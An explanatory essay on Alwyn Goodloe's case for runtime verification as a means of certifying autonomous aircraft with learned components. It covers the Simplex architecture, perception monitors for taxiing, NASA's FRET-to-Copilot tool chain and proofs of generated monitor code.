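# Alwyn Goodloe's case for runtime verification as assurance for autonomous aircraft

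## The certification problem and Goodloe's proposed answer

Alwyn Goodloe is a computer scientist at NASA's Langley Research Center in Hampton, Virginia, who specialises in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to establish what software will and will not do. Much of Goodloe's work concerns runtime verification, in which a program called a monitor checks a system's behaviour against a precise specification while the system runs, and reports or reacts to violations. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft's software on evidence produced before it enters service, and nobody yet knows how to produce that evidence for most software that learns. Goodloe proposes to make up for part of this missing evidence by using monitors in flight.

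Goodloe's staff page, *Alwyn E. Goodloe*, records a 2008 doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania, mainly on network security. Copilot, an open-source framework that turns a high-level specification into a monitor written in C, began that year with a NASA award. By 2010 Goodloe was at the National Institute of Aerospace and working with Lee Pike of the software company Galois. Their survey of the field, *Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Goodloe and Pike, 2010), left open whether monitors could make safety-critical embedded systems more reliable. Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* (2016) is the central statement of the argument, and *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* (2022) compares monitoring with other methods. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues,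 including Goodloe (2026), describe a tool that proves that a generated monitor matches its specification. The announcement of Copilot version 4.7.1 (2026) mentions its use at NASA in drone test flights and with rovers.

### How conventional software earns approval

According to Goodloe's 2021 slides, *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*, a company must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration on more than 1,500 safety criteria to certify a large passenger aircraft in the United States. Before anyone writes code, engineers identify hazards by asking how each function of the aircraft could fail, and grade the consequences as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade sets the safety objectives for everything that implements that function. The engineers then examine how component failures in the proposed design could lead to each hazard, and decide where the design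 needs redundancy or separation. A final assessment checks the finished system against the resulting safety requirements.

Meanwhile the engineers refine the functional requirements until they are exact enough to program from. In the 2022 paper, Goodloe gives the usual form of such a requirement. Let ψ describe the initial conditions, φ the required result and S the system. S is correct if, whenever it runs from a state where ψ holds, it terminates in a state where φ holds. An exact φ also defines wrong behaviour, so testers can check for it. At every step the engineers must show traceability, a documented link from the design, and eventually the code, back to the requirements and safety analyses.

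Testing follows DO-178C, the guidance civil aviation authorities use to judge airborne software. Testers have to show that the software meets its requirements and does nothing unintended, and they measure coverage, or how thoroughly their test inputs exercise the code. For the most critical software, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage. In Goodloe's summary, the tests must invoke every entry and exit point and bring every decision, and every condition within a decision, to each possible outcome. The summary omits the most important part of the criterion, that the tests must also show each condition changing the decision by itself. Suppose the code should allow reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, satisfy the criterion as Goodloe summarizes it, but code with "or" typed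 in place of "and" would pass them. The full criterion also requires tests in which only one condition is true, which would expose the mistake.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The target for flight-critical electronics is a probability of catastrophic failure no greater than one in a billion per hour of operation. *Copilot* (Pike, Wegmann and colleagues, 2012), which Goodloe co-wrote, explains that at this rate nobody expects the failure to occur within the operational life of an entire fleet.

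Nobody can confirm such a rate just by running the software, because the test would take too long. Butler and Finelli calculated the time required in a 1993 NASA Langley paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a test that runs n copies of a system, replaces any that fail, and stops after r failures. If the mean time to failure is μ, the expected length of the test is μr/n. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission makes μ about ten billion hours. Even with r = 1, which gives very poor statistical confidence, the test would last about 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. The per-hour target is ten times looser, so a test with one copy would last about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

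As a shortcut, they also tried extrapolating from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Proof does not solve the problem for whole systems either. In 2012 Pike and colleagues put the state of the art in full proof of correctness at roughly ten thousand lines of code, which took 20 engineer-years, while critical systems could have millions of lines.

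In the 2021 slides, Goodloe attributes aircraft safety to a small amount of safety-critical software, simple designs with predictable behaviour, enormously expensive verification, and backups that are not software, including the pilots. The billion-hour figure therefore rests partly on engineering judgement about design and process, which can be wrong. Goodloe and Pike describe a Boeing 777 on which an accelerometer failed in June 2001 but kept sending high readings, which the software was supposed to disregard. On 1 August 2005, as the aircraft climbed out of Perth as Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a second accelerometer failed, and a bug caused the software to use the first one's false readings. The nose pitched up, indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the display warned of overspeed and stall at the same time. The crew returned safely. Certification testing would probably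 not have revealed that sequence of events.

### Why learned components do not fit

Goodloe wrote in 2016 that DO-178C has no provisions for safety-critical systems that do not behave predictably at certification. A component that keeps learning in service is clearly such a system, since its future behaviour depends on what it encounters. A neural network that engineers train and then freeze is a less obvious case. It can give the same output for the same input every time, so "unpredictable" does not quite describe the problem.

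The 2022 paper contrasts machine learning with conventional software, in which programmers refine a specification into logic and data merely passes through it. In machine learning the examples determine the behaviour, or in Goodloe's phrase, "the data is the algorithm". Gigabytes of bird photographs may yield a good classifier, but they do not define what makes a bird a hummingbird. Testers therefore have no specification φ to test against, and nobody can trace the value of a particular weight to a requirement.

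The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that a 5 percent error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while critical subsystems need failure rates below one in a billion. The two figures measure different things, since one misread video frame need not endanger anyone. Still, they differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, a gap the report considers essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The report also finds that standards bodies are only beginning to address machine learning.

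### Monitors and the Simplex architecture

Engineers who cannot establish beforehand that every flight will go well can still check each flight in progress. Formally, a monitor takes a specification φ and a trace τ, the sequence of system states it has observed, and decides whether τ satisfies φ. For a drone, τ might be its position ten times a second and φ the rule that it always stays inside a permitted area. In *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, Goodloe, Scott and Perez (2024) distinguish proof, which covers every execution of a program, from testing, which covers chosen cases, and runtime verification, which detects a violation in the current execution. Runtime verification establishes much less than proof and takes much less effort, but it detects a violation only after it has occurred.

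A verdict does not move a control surface. Detecting a violation and keeping the aircraft safe are separate jobs, and for the second Goodloe takes as a model the Simplex architecture, the work of the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, Sha among them, presented it as a way to change control software safely while the system runs. Sha's article of 2001, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", gave the principle its name. Lecture slides based on Sha's own, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, show the three parts:

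- a complex subsystem with high performance and lower reliability;
- a simple subsystem with lower performance and high reliability, as the fallback;
- a safety check with the logic that switches between them.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or alter them. They then check that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

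The example is somewhat easier than flight control, because a program can retry a list but an aircraft cannot return to its state before a bad command. For control systems, Sha therefore has the system check commands before carrying them out, rejecting any that might lead to instability and accepting the rest. Sha's real-world case is the Boeing 777, whose complex normal controller should stay within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. This design addresses faults in the complex controller, but Flight 124's trouble began with false sensor data. A simple controller that relied on the same data would have had no better information about the aircraft's state.

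Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switching software, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have assumed. A monitor without a simple part to fall back on can still write to a log or sound an alarm, which is sometimes enough, but safety then depends on whoever reads the log or hears the alarm.

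### A conditional thesis

In the 2016 paper, Goodloe claims that runtime verification (RV) could protect a system that conventional means cannot assure, "but only if the RV itself can be trusted". As worded, this makes trustworthy monitoring a necessary condition. Elsewhere in the paper, Goodloe makes the stronger claim that high-assurance RV provides an assured level of safety even when the system under observation cannot be verified. That claim holds only if "high-assurance" includes a backup that works and a switch that acts in time.

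Goodloe reasons that monitoring can guarantee safety only if it is at least as reliable as the whole system has to be. The monitor and the backup must then meet the billion-hour target, and Butler and Finelli's arithmetic applies to them too. But the problem is smaller, because a monitor is generally a small program with a written specification, which proof tools can handle. The learned component is neither small nor specified in writing.

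Goodloe lists eleven challenges that a convincing argument would have to address. Engineers must derive the monitor's specification from requirements that domain experts have validated, state it precisely in a logic, and show that it is correct and that the data it refers to can be observed on the aircraft. The monitor's code must implement that specification and be traceable to the requirements. The monitor must survive the faults that disable the system under observation, must not disturb that system, and must not give attackers a way in. It must detect trouble early enough for a response, and the response must be safe to begin from any state the aircraft could be in. In 2016 Goodloe left security, early detection and the response to future work.

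### The alternatives

The 2022 paper considers four other routes to assurance. Testers have no standard of correctness for inputs outside the examples, and the common coverage measure for neural networks, activating every neuron, is easy to achieve and means little. Formal proof worked very well on small networks but had not scaled to larger ones, and researchers kept proving the same properties because so few had been stated precisely. Explainability can help investigators after an accident and help developers debug, but Goodloe finds it unclear what this adds to assurance, and explanations for ordinary users were still too technical. Licensing a machine like a pilot would require a test for the maturity that people gain through life experience and apprenticeship, but nobody understands that maturity well enough to write one.

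The remark about small examples is now somewhat out of date. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of benchmark problems; a year later eleven teams entered. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, completed a proof for a large 100-category image classifier by splitting the network's weights between two graphics processors. But memory remains the practical limit. In their account, the weights of a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take about four gigabytes, before counting the data the verifier needs to store. Verification is also NP-complete for the common ReLU networks, so in the worst case the running time of a complete method grows exponentially. Ladner, Kaulen and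 colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural-network verification an open problem.

Goodloe's other objection to proof, that there is no definition of a pedestrian or a runway to prove a network against, has held up better, because larger processors will not supply one. The property that researchers study most is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input leave the network's answer the same. A proof of it does not show that the answer was right. Goodloe says in the 2022 paper that runtime verification has the same weakness, since a monitor can check that an autopilot stays inside a well-defined boundary, but not that a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat.

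## Deciding what a monitor can check and writing it down

A monitor needs a rule to check, and for some systems nobody can write one. In the 2022 paper, Goodloe uses the term "actionable specification" for a requirement that engineers have refined into an exact statement of what the system must do. Goodloe advises engineers to concentrate on systems that have these specifications, and not to drop the demand for them because it is inconvenient.

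In the 2021 slides, Goodloe sorts uses of machine learning by this test. Some learned components do a job that conventionally built systems can also do, but do it better or more efficiently. A learned fuel-management system, for instance, might need much less computing power. ACAS Xu, which warns of a possible collision and recommends a manoeuvre, is similar. Because engineers know how to build collision-avoidance systems conventionally, they can also write down what a correct one does. The requirement that an autopilot stay inside a set boundary, or geofence, is even easier to specify. Other learned components do tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, chiefly perception, and their only specification is a large data set. For these, Goodloe writes that runtime assurance, the general name for Simplex-style designs, is "not effective".

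Whether a monitor can check a task depends on the task, not on the algorithm that performs it, and one aircraft can have some tasks that a monitor can check and others that it can't. If a drone's vision system mistakes a lake for a field, a geofence monitor can still detect the drone leaving its permitted area, but it will not prevent a landing in a lake inside that area.

Goodloe allows that engineers who cannot specify a learned component may still be able to specify safe operation in terms of other parts of the system. Work on automatic taxiing shows how much can be specified this way.

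### Monitors for learned perception

In these taxiing systems, a neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline, and a controller uses that estimate to steer. Nobody can specify exactly which images show a centreline two metres to the left. But the requirement to stay on the runway is easy to specify, and other instruments can measure the aircraft's position.

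*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace that used three independent estimates of the aircraft's distance from the centreline. One monitor integrates velocity from GPS, another finds the painted line by conventional edge detection, and a third integrates acceleration from inertial sensors when the other two are unavailable. The software selects the estimate with the highest confidence and makes the aircraft continue, slow down or halt. Cofer's team tested this with deliberately bad networks, including one trained only on morning images and used to taxi at four in the afternoon. Cofer concludes that the architecture keeps the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. The demonstration supports this for the defects the team tested, but Cofer gives no failure rate.

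In Cofer's design, the aircraft steers by the network because it is more accurate than the other sensors. The monitors use those sensors, and only have to be good enough to tell when the aircraft is getting too close to the edge. Cofer asks whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network, but leaves the question open. They can for following the centreline, because GPS measures position, but GPS cannot detect a person standing on the runway.

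In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), He and Schumann at NASA's Ames Research Center took a more statistical approach. They ran a similar system in a flight simulator for about three minutes at a time, choosing the conditions to explore the border between safe and unsafe behaviour. The network had learned only from images taken at 9 a.m. It did well around noon and got worse after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. They used results like these to write rules that a monitor can check. The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. If the aircraft is already well to the right, it may not point further right for more than ten seconds. The network's output may neither freeze nor jump about. They also found that one of two networks did better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts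 of the lens, so their monitor switches to the other network when it detects dirt there.

These rules are actionable specifications, but they describe conditions in which the network usually works rather than correct perception. They are also rather rough, since the permitted hours include half an hour after performance starts to drop. He and Schumann say the monitor gives assurance that the network it switches to will perform safely. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that this network performed safely in similar simulated conditions.

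*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that correct answers are often unavailable while a machine learning system runs. Engineers therefore watch for drift, a shift in the inputs or predictions away from the training data, as a proxy for error.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, instead put a probability on the network's error. They use labelled calibration images to turn the network's single position estimate into a set of positions that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, where the engineer chooses α. A filter then permits only steering actions that would be safe from every position in the set. In their taxiing case study, unsafe states could be less likely with this filter than with one that took the network's estimate as correct.

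The probability holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, so calibrating on morning images gives no guarantee for afternoon ones. The intended safety property also covers only one action at a time and assumes perfect perception afterwards. The method cannot realistically reach aviation's target, because with α at one in a billion it would need about a billion labelled images before it could exclude any position.

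Work from 2026 has not closed the gap. *GUARDIAN* (2026) adds a safety filter to simulated taxiing. Without the filter, an attacker who slightly alters the observations can push the aircraft past its safety limit. For landing, engineers can check whether the points a network marks on the runway are geometrically consistent, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) still calls monitoring of the network's internal features a critical gap. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the available methods come from separate research communities and each covers only part of the risk. Calling these monitors "not effective" is therefore too strong if it means useless, but they do not provide the level of assurance Goodloe asks for.

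Goodloe hopes to extract specifications from the training data. The 2022 paper points to persistent homology, a technique from topology that treats each training example as a point in a many-dimensional space and grows a ball around every point. As the balls merge, clusters join up, and loops appear and fill in. Features that last over a wide range of ball sizes probably belong to the data, while short-lived ones are probably noise. Goodloe reasons that if the data is the algorithm, a trained network should respect the lasting features, and a tester, proof tool or monitor could check that it does. Goodloe calls this "our best hope" for perception, but also basic research that will take time to reach industry. Even if it works, respecting the data seems to be weak evidence of safety. A network could respect every feature of a set of morning images and still fail in the afternoon, because the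 set contains no afternoon shadows.

### From an English requirement to C code

Even when a requirement can be specified, the specification can still be wrong. In the 2016 paper, Goodloe gives the example of a self-driving car that must not hit a pedestrian. Requiring five metres between the car and any object in its path is more exact, but it may not be what the safety expert wanted, because the car could never pull up close behind another at a traffic light. Goodloe therefore wants domain experts to validate the requirements first. Goodloe also wants monitors to check the assumptions on which safety depends.

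Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, Goodloe among them, wanted people to write requirements in restricted English and have software produce the monitors. Their project, Monitoring ICAROUS, was for ICAROUS, NASA's software for flying drones beyond the operator's sight. In their main example, a drone in flight must stay at least 250 feet from an intruder horizontally or 50 feet vertically. The requirement goes through four steps:

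1. In NASA's requirements tool, FRET, the user fills in up to six fields: the mode in which the requirement applies, any triggering condition, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the response. Here, in flight mode, the aircraft shall always satisfy "horizontal distance > 250 or vertical distance > 50".
2. FRET translates this into temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. In simplified form the result is H(flight → (h > 250 ∨ v > 50)), where H means "at every moment so far".
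3. A tool called Ogma translates the formula into Copilot, as a stream of true and false values.
4. Copilot generates C code, which calls a function supplied by the programmer when there is a violation.

The wording changed along the way from "at least 250" to "greater than 250", so if the intruder is exactly 250 feet away at the same altitude, the drone meets the English requirement but the monitor reports a violation. This hardly matters with real measurements, and it errs on the safe side. More significantly, Dutle and colleagues describe the original ICAROUS setting as 250 feet horizontally and 50 feet vertically. They must mean "or", since "and" would forbid an aircraft 10,000 feet directly overhead. FRET helps users catch such slips by showing a diagram and an explanation of each requirement, but the later tools will faithfully translate any that remain.

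The 2020 paper describes work in progress. A violation would only alert the operator, who would then have to bring the drone back to safety. Operators install ICAROUS once and normally change only its settings between flights, but new requirements would mean new C code, which would have to be installed before take-off.

Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors*, report a working version of the tool chain. In their example, if airspeed falls below 100 metres per second in flight, it must return to at least 100 within ten seconds. This requirement takes several lines to express in temporal logic, which is a good reason not to write it by hand. They ran the monitor in the X-Plane flight simulator and stalled an aircraft by increasing its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The alarm came on after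 airspeed had been below the threshold for ten seconds.

It then stayed on after the aircraft had recovered, because the formula tests whether the requirement has held throughout the flight. That suits a log, but a switch that depends on whether the aircraft is safe now needs a different rule. The requirement also mentions only speed, although Perez and colleagues say that avoiding a stall depends on the angle of attack too. They define "in flight" as an altitude above zero. If that means height above sea level, an aircraft parked at a mountain airport would count as in flight. None of these problems is a fault in the translation, and a proof that the C code matches the specification would not reveal them.

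Perez and colleagues also attached monitors to two published challenge problems from Lockheed Martin and fed the programs random inputs. The monitors detected violations, in agreement with earlier model checking, which searches a model's possible states exhaustively. Monitoring produced some results within seconds where model checkers had run out of time. Other researchers have used FRET for an aircraft engine controller, a lung ventilator and an inspection rover. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) includes a case where the developers had not formalised detailed requirements, so the researchers worked them out in FRET. Monitors from another tool then identified violations while the system ran.

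In 2022, real drone flights were still only planned. By 2024, Goodloe and colleagues were responding to requests from NASA engineers for protection against unsafe mode changes and loss of separation. Scott and colleagues report that drones at Langley have since flown with monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. They say the team wrote these properties in Copilot, so the flights do not test the full process of translating requirements from FRET's English into monitors.

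Scott and colleagues also present a separation monitor, as a case study in proving generated code correct. It is more useful than the 250-foot rule because it looks ahead. Horizontally, it checks whether the aircraft are already too close or on course to be within a set time. Vertically, it checks whether they are too close in altitude or will soon be at the same altitude. It reports a violation only if it finds a problem both horizontally and vertically.

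### A criterion for keeping aircraft apart

The 2016 paper works through a more mathematical specification. It concerns aircraft that plan their own routes using algorithms too unpredictable to certify. The monitor checks each planned manoeuvre against a criterion that other NASA researchers had discovered. Let **s** be one aircraft's horizontal position relative to the other, **v** its relative velocity after the manoeuvre, and D the minimum separation, typically 5 nautical miles. The manoeuvre passes if

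**s**·**v** ≥ ε (√(**s**·**s** − D²) / D) det(**s**,**v**)  and  ε det(**s**,**v**) ≤ 0.

The dot product **s**·**v** is negative when the aircraft are converging. The sign of the determinant, det(**s**,**v**) = s_x v_y − s_y v_x, depends on which side they will pass, and ε, which is 1 or −1, selects the permitted side. The square root is defined only while the aircraft are at least D apart.

Suppose **s** = (13, 0) and ε = 1. The factor in front of the determinant is √(169 − 25)/5, or 2.4. For a relative velocity of (−400, −200) knots, **s**·**v** is −5,200 and the determinant is −2,600. The right-hand side is then −6,240, so both conditions hold, and the aircraft pass about 5.8 miles apart. For (−400, −100) knots, **s**·**v** is still −5,200 but the right-hand side is −3,120, so the first condition fails, and the aircraft would come within about 3.2 miles of each other.

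A path that just touches a circle of radius 5 around the other aircraft goes 5 miles sideways for every 12 miles forward. The first velocity gives 6 miles sideways for every 12 forward, and the second gives only 3.

Goodloe's team wrote the criterion in Copilot and proved properties of it with Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. To prove a property, the team has Z3 search for values that make it false. If Z3 establishes that none exist, the property always holds.

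One property is that replacing **s** and **v** with −**s** and −**v** never changes the verdict, which is easy to confirm by hand because the minus signs cancel in every term. The two aircraft see each other's relative position and velocity with opposite signs, so they will agree if they use the same ε. Another property is that a manoeuvre cannot pass with both values of ε. This fails for the criterion as printed when the aircraft are flying directly apart, because the determinant is zero and either value passes. It does hold for converging aircraft, so the proof presumably used an assumption that Goodloe does not state.

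Neither property guarantees that the aircraft will stay five miles apart. Goodloe relies on domain experts for that assurance. They ran simulations and proved theorems about the criterion in PVS, a proof assistant that a person guides. Z3 could also prove many of the theorems, but a few involved continuous mathematics that fully automatic tools could not handle.

### Whether the data can be read

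A monitor can apply the criterion only if it can obtain **s** and **v**. The planned manoeuvre comes from a program on the aircraft, the aircraft's own position from its sensors, and the other aircraft's position and velocity from radio broadcasts. Goodloe calls the problem of obtaining such data observability, and has found that it often causes delays and sometimes prevents progress altogether.

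The aerospace engineers who formulate safety properties do not always know what data the onboard computers make available, and the hardware may be closed or proprietary. If they can't get the data they need, they have to add a sensor, change a message format or rewrite the specification around data they can get. Available data may still need filtering or be in the wrong coordinates, and a monitor that samples values at intervals can miss a brief change. Goodloe advises asking about observability early and often.

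This problem arose with NASA's own tools. FRET lets users invent any variable, so Dutle and colleagues needed a full list of the modes and signals in ICAROUS before they could restrict requirements to data that existed. Copilot's limitation was more basic. Early versions could not monitor arrays or C structs, which group several values together, yet nearly all the useful data on embedded systems is in one or the other. Goodloe and colleagues recall that researchers had to write a lot of custom code for each monitor, and that flight engineers found the framework too clunky to use. The team eventually rewrote most of it.

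Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, faced the same issue at Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft. Their software checks at start-up that every input in the specification matches some data from the aircraft. They have used it in a test flight to send a monitor's reports to the remote pilot's ground station.

The data can be false even when the inputs match. Aircraft broadcast their positions through a system called ADS-B, and attackers can fake the signals. The industry standard for collision avoidance on drones therefore requires a second sensor, and Baumeister and colleagues wrote a monitor that compares its readings with the ADS-B data. A monitor that relied on ADS-B alone would have no **s** or **v** for an aircraft without a transmitter, so it would raise no alarm.

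## Building a monitor that can be trusted on board

Adding a monitor to an aircraft also adds software, and often wiring, that can fail. In 2010 Goodloe and Pike set four conditions that a monitor has to meet before it benefits the system under observation:

- Functionality: the monitor does not change what the system does, unless the system violates its specification.
- Schedulability: the monitor does not make the system miss its deadlines, with the same exception.
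- Reliability: the system is at least as reliable with the monitor as without it.
- Certifiability: the monitor does not require undue changes to the system's code.

The reliability condition allows a monitor to add faults of its own, as long as it prevents more failures than it causes. Suppose a system fails 100 times in 100 million hours, and adding a monitor causes 20 more failures but prevents 90 of the original ones. The total falls to 30, so the condition holds. But the condition only compares the system with and without the monitor, so a system can meet it and still miss the one-in-a-billion target. In this example, 30 failures is 300 times what the target allows.

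Goodloe and Pike point out that the condition is easiest to meet when hidden design errors have made a system less reliable than its engineers calculated. But engineers don't know how often undiscovered errors will cause failures, so they can rarely calculate whether the condition holds for a real aircraft.

Certifiability is a matter of degree. In the worst case, engineers would have to repeat the whole verification with the monitor installed. Goodloe and Pike thought that frameworks that rewrite the monitored program, as most did, would generally make the re-evaluation too burdensome.

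### Reading data at the right moment

Those frameworks insert code into the watched program to report events as they happen. The extra code takes time to run, which can disrupt the timing of a program with hard deadlines. Copilot instead reads the program's variables at regular intervals and leaves its code unchanged. In their first paper on Copilot, Pike and colleagues said only that this might make recertification less onerous, not that it would avoid it.

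Sampling can miss a value or read the same value twice, which they illustrate with a variable that should repeat the pattern 0, 1, 1. If the variable correctly takes the values 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 but the monitor misses the second 0, it reads 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and wrongly rejects the sequence. If the variable instead takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, which break the pattern, and the monitor reads the first 1 twice, it gets 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and wrongly accepts the sequence.

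Pike and colleagues avoid missed or repeated readings by running the monitor and the program it watches from a shared clock on a fixed schedule. If the program always updates a variable in one time slot and the monitor always reads it in another, the monitor reads each value exactly once. They conclude that the monitor then cannot wrongly reject a sequence of values, but can wrongly accept one if the program strays from its schedule and happens to hold the expected values at the sampling times.

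The claim about rejection is true partly by definition. If the two programs lose synchronisation, the monitor can reject correct values, and Pike and colleagues count this as a fault that the monitor should report. That is reasonable if the monitor only logs faults, but in a Simplex design the aircraft could stop using a controller that was working properly.

A shared clock is also harder to provide when the monitor has its own processor. Goodloe and Pike note that separate clocks agree only to within a small margin. A signal that changes within that margin can be on time by one clock and late by another, so a monitor that checks deadlines can mistake an on-time signal for a late one, or the reverse. By 2016, Goodloe reported that sampling had worked very well on operating systems with predictable scheduling, where the team used analysis and experiments to check that the sampling was fast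 enough, but could not make strong claims for other systems.

The sampling rate also affects what a specification means. In an example from Pike and colleagues, the fuel injector should not be running if the engine temperature has risen more than 2.3 degrees within 0.2 seconds. At ten samples a second, Copilot compares each temperature with the one two samples earlier. If the sampling rate doubles but the specification stays the same, the comparison covers only 0.1 seconds.

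### From streams to a C function

Engineers write Copilot specifications inside Haskell, a general-purpose programming language whose compiler catches errors such as using a number where a true-or-false value belongs. The basic unit of a specification is the stream, a sequence of values over time. Scott and colleagues use the example of a thermostat to explain how Copilot translates specifications to C.

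The thermostat's sensor supplies a number from 0 to 255, representing temperatures from −50 to 100 °C. The specification turns these numbers into a stream of temperatures by multiplying each by 150/255 and subtracting 50. This stream begins with five preset values of 19.5, and a second stream averages five consecutive temperatures. Two triggers make the monitor call the function "heaton" if the average is below 18 and "heatoff" if it is above 21.

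A stream is infinite, but this average needs only five values at a time. Copilot checks that no stream depends on future inputs or needs an unlimited history, and then generates C code that keeps the five temperatures in a ring buffer, an array of fixed length with an index that marks the oldest value. The program calls a function named "step" at each clock tick. This function works out the average and calls "heaton" or "heatoff" if necessary. It then overwrites the oldest temperature with the new one and moves the index along, returning to the start after the fifth place.

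If the first two sensor readings are 150 and 95, the temperatures are about 38.2 and 5.9 degrees. The first call to "step" tests the average of the starting values, 19.5, takes no action, and stores 38.2. The second call gets an average of 23.2, turns the heating off, and stores 5.9. The third gets an average of 20.5 and calls neither function. Because "step" tests the average before storing the new temperature, it responds to each reading one tick late. This delay hardly matters in a thermostat, but the designer of a flight monitor has to allow for it.

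The generated code has no loops or recursion and never asks for more memory while it runs, so engineers can work out its memory use in advance. Its running time is nearly as predictable. *Runtime Verification for Ultra-Critical Systems* (Pike, Niller and Wegmann, 2011) uses "constant time" to mean that the program executes the same number of statements whichever path it takes. The actual time can still vary, for example when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. Copilot also cannot guarantee how long the functions "heaton" and "heatoff" take, because the user writes them.

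### Checking the generated code

Someone who knows C could probably compare the thermostat's code with its specification by eye, but this is not realistic for larger monitors. About 200 lines of Copilot for an airspeed monitor became nearly 4,000 lines of C.

The team began with random testing. Their tool, based on Haskell's QuickCheck, generates a random specification, runs it in Copilot's interpreter, compiles it to C and compares the results. By 2011, Pike and colleagues had tested millions of specifications this way. They found a number of bugs in early versions, and also found that Haskell and the C compiler GCC treated some floating-point numbers differently, though both followed the standard. In 2024, Goodloe and colleagues still listed random tests among the checks run before any change enters the main version of Copilot.

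Random tests can miss a rare case, so the team added proofs. In 2016 Goodloe described a version of Copilot that generated a contract for each small C function, stating what the function must return. Copilot derived the contract from the specification, separately from the code, and Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, proved that the function satisfied it. These proofs did not cover floating-point problems, such as results too large to represent. The team used other analyses to look for those. One found a division by zero, and another gave a warning for every floating-point operation. In Goodloe's example, the warnings disappeared only after the team supplied realistic limits on position and velocity by hand.

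CopilotVerifier, the tool that Scott and colleagues describe, needs less manual work. It does not prove that Copilot's compiler is always right. It produces a new proof for each monitor, that the specification and the C code stay in step. The method resembles a proof by induction:

1. The verifier shows that the C buffers initially hold the same values as the streams. For the thermostat, this means checking five values of 19.5.
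2. It assumes that streams and buffers match at some arbitrary tick, using symbols in place of actual temperatures, and advances both by one tick.
3. It shows that they still match, that the C code has not read or written outside its arrays, and that both versions call the same functions with the same arguments.

For the thermostat, advancing by one tick gives 44 statements to prove: ten that values match, thirty that array positions are within bounds, and four that the calls agree. The verifier passes them to an automatic solver, normally Z3. Since the argument works from any tick, it covers a flight of any length.

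While building the verifier, the team ran it on Copilot's own test examples and found several bugs in Copilot. One was in signum, a function that gives the sign of a number. The specification language defined the signum of 0 as 0, but the generated C code returned 1. Other bugs made the C code use memory incorrectly, and Scott and colleagues think random testing would have been unlikely to catch some of these. The team has fixed all the bugs. The project took just under a year, whereas proving a whole compiler correct has usually taken several people several years.

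The verifier sometimes fails to prove that correct code is correct. In one example, a specification alternates between the two positions of a two-element array. The verifier replaces the stored position with an arbitrary number, so it cannot prove that the position is within bounds. The user can complete the proof by adding this as an assumption, but if an assumption is false, the proof no longer guarantees that the code is correct.

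The proof also depends on assumptions that the verifier does not check. The C compiler Clang must correctly translate the C code into the lower-level form that the verifier analyses, and the verifier's models of that form and of Copilot must be accurate. Scott and colleagues admit that they have no robust test of the Copilot model beyond careful engineering and comparison with the interpreter. The functions that users write, such as "heatoff", must not corrupt the monitor's memory. The verifier examines code that Clang has compiled with optimisation turned off, so engineers who use a higher setting or another compiler for the aircraft rely on that compiler to preserve the program's meaning.

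Solvers handle floating-point arithmetic poorly, so by default the verifier treats an operation such as a square root as an unknown function. It checks that the specification and the C code apply the same operations to the same inputs in the same order. This shows that they compute the same formula, but not that the formula gives a sensible result. For the aircraft separation monitor, the verifier proved in less than a second that the C code raises an alarm exactly when the specification does, but it did not check for division by zero.

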